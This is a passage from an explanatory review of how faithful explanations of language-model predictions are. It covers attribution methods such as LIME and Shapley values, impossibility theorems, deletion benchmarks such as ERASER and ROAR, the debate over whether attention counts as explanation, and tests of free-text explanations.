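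LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many versions of the text with different words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear function that predicts the model's output based on which words are present, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in this function.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time in random order and noting how much the output changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a text of n words, it is

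φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. A text of 20 words has more than a million possible sets of words, so software estimates the values from a sample.

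The method also requires a choice about what it means for a word to be absent. SHAP, its most widely used version, averages over other values that the missing features could take. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. One uses only values that fit the features still present, and the other ignores whether they fit. The second is much easier to estimate and is mainly used in practice, although it can create unrealistic combinations of features.

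### One phrase, two signs

An invented sentiment model gives a score of 0 to an empty text, −0.2 to "not", 0.8 to "good" and −0.6 to "not good".

The two words can be added in either order. Adding "good" first raises the score from 0 to 0.8, and adding it after "not" lowers the score from −0.2 to −0.6, a change of −0.4. The Shapley value of "good" is the average of 0.8 and −0.4, which is 0.2. For "not", the changes are −0.2 when it comes first and −1.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.8. The two values add up to −0.6, the score of the whole phrase.

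Leave-one-out uses only the second step of each order. Removing "good" from the phrase raises the score from −0.6 to −0.2, so "good" gets −0.4. Removing "not" raises it from −0.6 to 0.8, so "not" gets −1.4.

The two scores for "good" have opposite signs, although both are correct. Leave-one-out measures the word's effect on the score by deleting it from this phrase. The Shapley value averages that effect with the effect of "good" on its own, which is positive. It would be wrong to conclude from the Shapley value of +0.2 that "good" was keeping the score up, because deleting the word raises the score.

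The model's four outputs fit the formula f(s, t) = −0.2s + 0.8t − 1.2st, where s is 1 if "not" is present and t is 1 if "good" is. The last term is the interaction between the words, and the two methods disagree because they handle it differently. Leave-one-out assigns the full −1.2 to each word, so "good" scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The Shapley value assigns half of it to each word, so "good" scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

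The formula also allows fractional amounts of a word, so gradient methods apply to it. The gradient at the full phrase gives the leave-one-out scores, and integrated gradients from the empty text give the Shapley values. These matches are due to the simple formula and do not hold for models in general. LIME's scores can fall anywhere between the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values, depending on how it weights versions of the phrase with missing words. With equal weights for all versions, LIME returns the Shapley values, and as the weights fall more steeply with each missing word, its scores approach those of leave-one-out. If each missing word halves the weight, "good" gets exactly 0.

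| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, gradient | −1.4 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing word | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

All of these methods work from the function that turns inputs into outputs, so two models with the same outputs for every possible input get the same scores, even if they work differently inside. If Lyu and colleagues are right about sorting algorithms, such scores can describe how a model responds to changes in its input, but not the steps it takes.

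### No free lunch

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that the disagreement between methods has a general cause. They prove that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a linear function in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use, meaning which altered inputs count and how much, and in how they measure the approximation's error.

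Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns an explanation's error outside the chosen neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any simple function can achieve. Then for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. By the definition of d, every simple function is wrong by at least d on some input, so the proof is to find that input and build a neighbourhood around it.

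In the "not good" example, a constant plus one score per word cannot reproduce all four outputs. The best such function is off by 0.3 on each output, and any other is off by more on at least one. So d is 0.3 if the error is the absolute difference, and no choice of weights in LIME can bring the error below 0.3 on all four versions.

The exception to the theorem is when the model is itself a simple function of the same kind as the explanation, so that d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The second neighbourhood may also be one that nobody cares about. Once a user has specified the changes of interest, one explanation is best for those changes, and Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method on that basis. For inputs that are either present or absent, they recommend methods that remove features, such as LIME and SHAP. For discrete inputs with more than two values, they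 consider none of the eight methods suitable. Text can be either kind of input, depending on whether the user wants to know the effect of deleting a word or of replacing it with one of thousands of others.

The result also applies to tests of explanations. Han and colleagues compared seven methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced those features with zeros, and plain gradients did best when the test added random noise. Which method performs best therefore depends partly on the test a researcher chooses.

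### When a score is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result about a narrower group of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

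The theorem is about people who use scores to predict what a model would do if one feature changed. A loan applicant, for instance, might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. The applicant sees the score for income and has to decide between the two possibilities. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the decision rule by its sensitivity and specificity, the probabilities of getting the answer right when one possibility is true and when the other is. They require the rule to work for every model that might be behind the score. For any rule based only on the score, they prove that

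specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already achieves this.

In a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline. If both outputs are 0.5, the score is 0, whether the function is flat, rising steeply or falling steeply near x. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same score as it would in the one-feature model. So for any score and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both.

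The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is normally true. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, which is true of neural networks of ordinary size. The theorem covers continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem therefore applies to small changes in a word's embedding, but not directly to deletion, where a word has only two states. The "not good" example shows that a Shapley value can have the wrong sign for deletion too.

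Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint about counterexamples seems to apply here, since a rule fails if it is wrong about one possible model, and scores may be more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this. In reply, they prove that for a very simple family of models with one random coefficient, the sign of the score is wrong about the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near chance. These results suggest that the problem also occurs in trained networks, but none of the experiments used text, so they do not show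 how often it occurs in language models.

All the methods still recover a linear model correctly, and gradients, unlike complete and linear methods, are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with enough runs this detects whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided that there is a limit on how fast its output can change. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but testing a single word takes little computation. To find out what a model does without the word "good", a user can delete it and run the model again. The resulting change in output is the leave-one-out score.

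### Later theorems

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider retraining the same kind of model. If two features are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that stays the same across runs is then unfaithful to one of the models, unless it declares a tie. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that it puts every pair of features in order.

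The core argument is sound, but it applies to fewer explanations than the title suggests. It concerns the overall importance of features in a model, and someone asking why a particular model made one decision does not need a ranking that stays the same after retraining. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and it wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both.

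Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation adds to what a user already knows. The user starts out knowing only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The model's prediction for one input rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the functions that remain are less complex as a group, measured by how well they can fit random labels. For a linear model, a gradient is as informative as possible, because together with the prediction it determines the whole function. But if the function may also have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at one point describes only the ripple there.

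From this definition, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, and that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply the function can bend or on the depth of the tree. They conclude that explanations of complex models provide no tangible information about the decision function.

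That conclusion depends on a demanding definition, by which counterfactual explanations are also uninformative for differentiable functions. Yet a rejected applicant who learns that an extra £2,000 of income would have changed the decision has learned something true and useful about it, though not how the model treats anyone else. The theorem is a much bigger problem for an auditor who hopes to infer a model's general behaviour from explanations of individual cases.

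As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest supplying more than the explanation of a single point. A developer could state how simple or stable the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative with a guarantee of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg's second scale, faithfulness by region of the input space, would need similar guarantees. The proofs are for tables of numbers, where a region is easy to define. For text, someone would first have to decide which sentences count as close to each other.

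## Deletion experiments on highlighted words

If a model based its answer on the highlighted words, deleting them should change the answer. Researchers can check this by running the model again on the altered text, without defining what the model's reasoning consists of. Most automatic tests of faithfulness already worked this way when *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two measurements that later studies adopted.

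### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER is a benchmark, meaning a shared collection of datasets and scoring rules. Its seven datasets range from sentence pairs with an average of 16 words to reports of clinical trials with an average of 4,761. In each dataset, people marked the parts of the text that support the correct answer. How well a model's highlights match these human ones is a measure of plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues run the model on the full text, on the text without the highlighted words, and on the highlighted words alone:

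comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(highlight removed)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlight only)

Here p is the probability of the answer the model gave for the full text, whether or not that answer was correct.

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Deleting the highlighted words lowers the probability to 0.40, while keeping only those words gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, because the probability drops sharply without the highlighted words and barely changes when only those words remain. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the highlighted words were sufficient. Either score can be negative. If deleting the highlighted words had raised the probability to 0.95, comprehensiveness would be −0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the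 claim that those words were the reason for the answer.

The test would reveal the misleading highlight from the fact-checking model that answered "refuted" because of the word "never". The highlight ranked "railway", "line" and "trains" highest, but deleting them would leave the probability of "refuted" almost unchanged, so comprehensiveness would be close to zero.

A model can rely on the highlighted words and still get a low comprehensiveness score. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "tedious", deleting "dreadful" may change little because "tedious" is enough for a negative verdict. Longer highlights can also affect the results, since one that covered nearly the whole text would do well on both measures. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also report results for random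 word scores.

These are their results for three of the datasets, with comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better):

| Method | Film reviews | Fact-checking (FEVER) | Inference (e-SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
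| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME had the best scores on both measures in six of the seven datasets, and gradients did best on the clinical trials. Attention was barely distinguishable from random on fact-checking. But attention matched the human highlights best in five of the seven datasets, so someone judging the methods by eye would probably have preferred it.

LIME may have had an advantage because its own scores come from deleting words. Han and colleagues found a similar match between method and test on tabular data. Scores on these tests are also hard to compare across datasets, because they depend on the model. Random highlights had a sufficiency of 0.487 on e-SNLI but 0.005 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which the model performed poorly. A sufficiency of 0.1 would therefore be excellent on e-SNLI but worse than random on BoolQ.

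### The dispute over attention

Attention's poor scores followed a year of debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the common assumption that they do. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

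They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, mostly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. They measured agreement with a rank correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out scores was similarly weak. In simpler models that process each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84. Recurrent networks mix information between words, which would explain the difference.

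To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in a trained model. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was identifying diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth either, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

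Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself, ignoring any mixing of information before that layer. They set chosen weights to zero in trained classifiers for reviews and questions and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in the main model they report, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset.

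Serrano and Smith removed items in order of importance until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals to change it. Ranking by attention often worked better than a random order, but ranking by gradients worked better still. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

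Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand breaks the model. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which made them much easier to find. They had not shown that any single trained model would produce such weights throughout a dataset. Even if another explanation exists, the original one may still be valid.

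Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. First, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so they set those datasets aside, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. On the diabetes task, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied a lot between runs, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

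In the third test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.753 with these weights, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. Finally, they succeeded in training complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's performance with very different weights. But on three of the four datasets, the simpler network performed much worse with these models' weights than with the original ones, with an F1 score of 0.503 on the diabetes task.

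The third test is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain individual predictions. A dictionary of emotionally charged words would also help a simple network classify film reviews, but it would not show which of those words a particular model had relied on.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that attention in these recurrent models agrees poorly with other importance measures, and that a model can reach nearly the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warned researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether an explanation can be one of several plausible accounts or must show what the model's answer depended on. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and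 Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers with the second goal were so concerned with attention when they already had methods that measure the importance of input words directly.

### When the deletion does the damage

Deleting words can make the results hard to interpret. Removing "wooden" and "no sense" from "The acting is wooden and the plot makes no sense" leaves "The acting is and the plot makes". For a model trained on whole sentences, this is probably unlike anything in the training data. The model's output on such an out-of-distribution input may be erratic. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the cause may be the loss of words that supported the answer, or it may be the broken sentence. The problem is often worse in tests of sufficiency, where the model receives only "wooden no sense".

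Serrano and Smith guarded against a similar problem inside the network. After setting some attention weights to zero, they rescaled the others so that the total was still 1. Otherwise the layer's output would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

Random deletion is a partial control because it removes the same number of words. In the ERASER film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random words and 0.187 for the words LIME chose, so the number of deleted words cannot explain the whole difference. But random deletion may remove many words like "the" and "of", while LIME may choose words that hold a sentence together, so part of the difference may still come from damage to the sentence.

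### Retraining, or training with holes

One solution is to train the model on texts with missing words. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed this approach for image classifiers and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). To apply it to text, a researcher deletes from every training and test example the words that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion, the method found words that mattered. Because the new model was trained on texts with missing words, their unfamiliarity is not a plausible reason for the drop.

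Retraining takes a lot of computation. To compare four methods at ten levels of deletion, a researcher must train 40 new models, and several times as many to average out chance differences between training runs. ERASER reuses the existing model, so it needs no retraining.

A more serious drawback is that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. The fact-checking model relied on "never", so a faithful highlight would mark that word. But once "never" is removed from the training data, a new model can learn to use the evidence about the railway line and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the faithful highlight a poor score.

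Madsen, Meade and colleagues addressed this redundancy with Recursive ROAR in 2021. They mask only some of the words, retrain, recalculate the importance scores with the new model, and then mask more. If the new model has switched to the railway evidence, a good method should highlight that evidence in the next round, and accuracy should eventually fall. They found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. The recursion makes the test take longer, because each round needs the model from the previous one and researchers cannot train them all at once. Recursive ROAR also evaluates a method over a series of models, so researchers cannot use it to check whether one particular explanation given to a loan applicant is faithful.

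In both versions, the positions of the deleted words may also reveal the label, because the choice of words to delete depends on the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the positions of highlighted words could predict a model's output better than chance. A retrained model could learn to use these positions and stay accurate even though the important words were missing.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid repeated retraining by masking words while they train the model for its task. They replace varying shares of the words in some examples with a mask symbol and leave other examples intact. The method suits models such as BERT because these have already learned to fill in masked words. The same model makes the predictions and undergoes the deletion test, which requires only a few extra runs. Statistical tests supported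 the claim that masked texts were no longer out-of-distribution for these models. Explanation methods that use masking also became more faithful.

The drawback is that somebody has to train the model this way before using it, so an auditor cannot apply the method to a model that a bank already uses or to one available only through a company's interface. Training a second version with masks would not help much, because that version might rely on different words from the original. For a developer choosing how to train a new classifier, though, this seems the best of the three options, since the model under test is the one people will use.

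### Comparing words, pairs and phrases

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, returned to ordinary deletion and compared highlights based on scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. They calculated each kind of score with techniques based on Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. They tested BERT and the encoder-decoder model BART on natural language inference and fact-checking. Because phrases contain more words, they adjusted the comparison so that every method deleted the same number of words.

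These experiments measured only whether the predicted label changed, so a drop in its probability from 0.90 to 0.55 in a two-class task counts as no change. A higher sufficiency score is better here, the opposite of ERASER's.

Two models, two tasks and three techniques gave 12 comparisons. Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in seven and pairs of words in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven, perhaps because a phrase makes more sense on its own than scattered words do. On fact-checking, however, both kinds of pair had little or no advantage over random highlights in sufficiency. Phrase pairs matched human highlights better than single words did, even though they were less comprehensive.

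Sun and colleagues also measured simulatability by training a second model to predict the first model's outputs. Phrase pairs helped the second model most in nine of the 12 comparisons and raised its F1 score by up to 7.9 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the second model was given the highlights during the test as well as in training. It could have learned to infer the first model's output from which words were highlighted, even if the highlights were not faithful.

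The best technique also varied by model. For single words, attention had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT, while Shapley values had the highest on BART. Integrated gradients were generally weaker on comprehensiveness but agreed best with human highlights on fact-checking. Attention was therefore competitive here, although it had done badly in ERASER, which used different models and a different way of scoring.

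### Cases with a known source

Another way to avoid the out-of-distribution problem is to build cases in which the source of the answer is known. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, did this for questions that a model can answer either from memory or from a passage in the prompt. In one example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the passage places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good highlight should mark the passage as important. If it answers "Newport", the passage should matter less. Other cases use an irrelevant passage or two competing passages.

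The study, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, covers four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. It compares integrated gradients with three other methods. Feature ablation, a form of leave-one-out, replaces each word with a blank symbol. The other two methods use attention heads, units that each compute their own set of weights. The attention method displays the weights of one influential head in the last layer. MechLight, the researchers' own method, searches the whole network for the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and displays that head's weights.

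The first two rows of the table show how much of the uncertainty about the answer's source is removed by knowing the scores of the five top-ranked words in each passage. The last row is for a single conflicting passage and shows how high each method ranks the answer word, where 1 means first place, 0.5 second and 0.1 tenth.

| Measure | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients | Attention | MechLight |
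|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or conflicting passage | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% | 16.5% |
| Which of two passages | 17.9% | low | low | 24.9% |
| Rank of the answer word | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 | 0.345 |

(In the last row, the figure for attention is a mean and the others are medians.)

Even the best methods remove at most a quarter of the uncertainty about an answer's source. Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention did so badly, because both score well on conventional faithfulness tests. If they do, a good result in a deletion test does not guarantee that a highlight can show where an answer came from.

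All four methods got worse as passages became longer. When there were two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages. So if most of the highlighted words are in the second document, the method's bias may be the reason, although Sun and colleagues note that the models themselves may also be sensitive to position.

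MechLight did best overall, but it needs the rival answer to choose a head. The other methods did not have that information, and in ordinary use nobody supplies it. The test cases are also simple, with short answers that each come from one source. They show which methods fail under easy conditions, but a method that passes might still fail when a model combines several documents.

Another limitation of the measure in the last row is that it may count partly faithful highlights as misses. Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset and found that highlights often marked words next to the answer, words from the question, or generic words and punctuation. Marking punctuation is probably a real failure. But the model needs the question to determine which city to return, so a highlight on "in what country" may be partly faithful.

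No method did best on all these tasks. Integrated gradients came second in finding the answer word, but its highlights barely helped users judge whether the model had used the passage. Feature ablation helped users judge this but did poorly at finding the answer word. LIME did best in ERASER, but neither of the two later studies included it, so it is unclear whether it would also do best on their tasks. A developer who needs highlights has to compare methods on the system that will use them, with random highlights as a baseline and texts as long as the ones the system will process.

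## Experiments on free-text explanations

A deletion test removes the input words that an explanation marks as important, so it cannot be used on free-text explanations, which do not mark words. A free-text explanation may repeat an input word without presenting it as a reason for the model's answer. Researchers instead change the input and read what the model then writes, or check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

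### Learning from human reasons

Many models learned to write explanations by imitating people. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, an influential dataset that adds a human-written reason for the label to each example in a collection of natural language inference data. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, a model trained on e-SNLI learns to produce human-sounding reasons, however it arrived at the label. A model that compares the premise with the hypothesis is trained to produce the same explanation as a model that relies only on cues in the hypothesis. Imitation therefore rewards plausibility, even when every human reason in the dataset is correct.

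Many of the explanations in e-SNLI also follow simple patterns, such as "X is the same as Y". *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a published list of templates covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training data. After a model predicts a label, it can fill in the matching template convincingly, regardless of how it reached that label.

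### Inserting a word that changes the answer

Nobody knows all the reasons for a model's answer, but if inserting a word changes the answer, an explanation of the new answer should mention that word. Atanasova and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They insert words into a text until the model's answer changes, then have the model explain its new answer. If the explanation contains none of the inserted words, they count it as unfaithful.

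In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the answer to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

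Atanasova and colleagues used two methods to find words that would change a model's answer when inserted into a text. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they also trained a second model to suggest words that would make a different label more likely. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions. They tested versions of the language model T5 trained on e-SNLI and two datasets of common-sense questions, ComVE and CoS-E. With both methods together, they could change the answer for 57% to 67% of the texts. In the worst of four model designs, they found inserted words that changed the answer but were not mentioned in the explanation for 37% of the texts in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE and 59% in CoS-E.

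Atanasova and colleagues stress that these percentages are not estimates of how many explanations are unfaithful. A text counts if a single insertion goes unmentioned, so a longer search would find more failures. Later studies also search differently. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for instance, prompts GPT to write 20 insertions for each text, so its rates are hard to compare with the original ones.

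An inserted word can also change an answer without being the reason for it. It might draw the model's attention to another part of the sentence, and an explanation that cited that part would be faithful but fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this problem, suspect such cases are rare, and leave the question to later work. The problem matters little in the suit example, because the explanation there gives a false reason.

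Their other test works in the opposite direction, building a new input from the reasons in the explanation. One model called a pair of sentences neutral and explained: "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave the model "People are talking" as a premise and "They are having a chat" as a hypothesis, it answered "entailment" rather than "neutral", so the explanation failed the test. On ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed, depending on the model design. On e-SNLI, explanations failed for under 10% of all test examples, but the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of those examples.

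### Leaving out what does not matter

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two flaws in the insertion test. First, a model could pass every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation, but a useful explanation has to mention the words that matter and leave out the rest. Second, the test records only whether a word had an effect, not how large the effect was. An insertion that raises the probability of a label from 49% to 51% can change the answer and count, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not count.

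Siegel and colleagues replace the verdict with a correlation. For every insertion, they measure how far the model's probabilities moved:

shift = ½ × Σ |P(label before) − P(label after)|

The sum runs over all the labels, so the shift is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model moved from complete certainty in one label to complete certainty in another. In one example, inserting "joyous" into a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage produced a shift of 0.7 when the hypothesis was "The horses are scrawny." The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which mentions the word. The score for a model is the correlation between shift and mention over many insertions:

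score = (mean shift if mentioned − mean shift if not) / (standard deviation of shifts) × √(m(1 − m))

where m is the share of insertions that the explanations mention.

Suppose four insertions produce shifts of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If the explanations mention only the first two, the mean shift is 0.6 for the mentioned insertions and 0.1 for the others, and the score is 0.96. If they mention the first and third instead, the means are 0.4 and 0.3, and the score falls to 0.19. Repeating the whole input does not raise the score, because it leaves no unmentioned insertions for comparison.

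Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, with 20 human-written explanations in the prompt as examples. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it explained its answer afterwards:

| Measure | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, word not mentioned | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
| Correlation of shift and mention | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

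ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options, has the best result on the original test and the worst on the new one. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. This is strong evidence that wordier explanations score better on the original test.

The largest model had the highest correlation on e-SNLI, and also on the other two datasets when it answered before explaining. Neither order was consistently better. Explanations written after the answer scored higher at all three sizes on e-SNLI, while explanations written before the answer did so on ComVE.

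Explanations written without any access to the model's reasons could still produce a high correlation. "Joyous" is relevant to whether horses are scrawny, so it is likely to affect the answer, and anyone justifying that answer would probably mention it. An irrelevant adverb is unlikely to affect the answer or be mentioned. A model that simply wrote plausible explanations would therefore get a positive score. The test also checks only whether the word appears in the explanation. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they do not look for synonyms and that an illogical explanation would score well if it contained the right words.

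*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), by the same four researchers, simplifies the calculation. Its phi-CCT score correlates two yes-or-no variables, whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. This brings back the abrupt threshold between 49% and 51%, but phi-CCT accounts for most of the variation in the original score and still gives no credit for repeating everything.

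### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, introduced in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), tests explanations without inserting words into the input. It is based on the idea that the same parts of the input should influence the answer and the explanation. The method calculates Shapley values for how much each input word contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two lists.

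For the fact-checking model that answered "refuted" because of the word "never", the scores for the answer might be 0.7 for "never", 0.2 for "railway" and 0.1 for "trains". The explanation is about the railway line, so its scores might be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional, is 0.44. This low value would suggest that the explanation draws on different evidence from the answer, even though the explanation is correct about the bridge.

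Parcalabescu and Frank argue that many published tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency, because they compare one output of the model with another. They use the same term for what their own measure, CC-SHAP, captures. CC-SHAP shows which input words affect the answer and which affect the explanation, but not the computation in between. It also ignores what the explanation says. If a model wrote that "never" played no part in its verdict, the word could still strongly influence that sentence and so raise the similarity.

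Low self-consistency seems more informative than high self-consistency. If the word "never" determined the verdict but did not influence the explanation, the explanation is unlikely to be an accurate report. If the word influenced both, the explanation may still describe its role incorrectly. But some mismatch is normal, because an explanation has to mention people and objects that had little to do with the answer.

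The calculation is also slow. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* that it takes more than four minutes per example, and they note that the original evaluation used only about 100 examples.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead use a test based on simulatability. They argue that reading a faithful explanation should make anyone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. Unlike the insertion test, this test does not depend on finding a mistake by the model, so it should remain informative as models improve.

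In one experiment, the model under test receives a description of, for example, a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives the description, the answer and a new patient's record that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the first model on the new patient to check both predictions.

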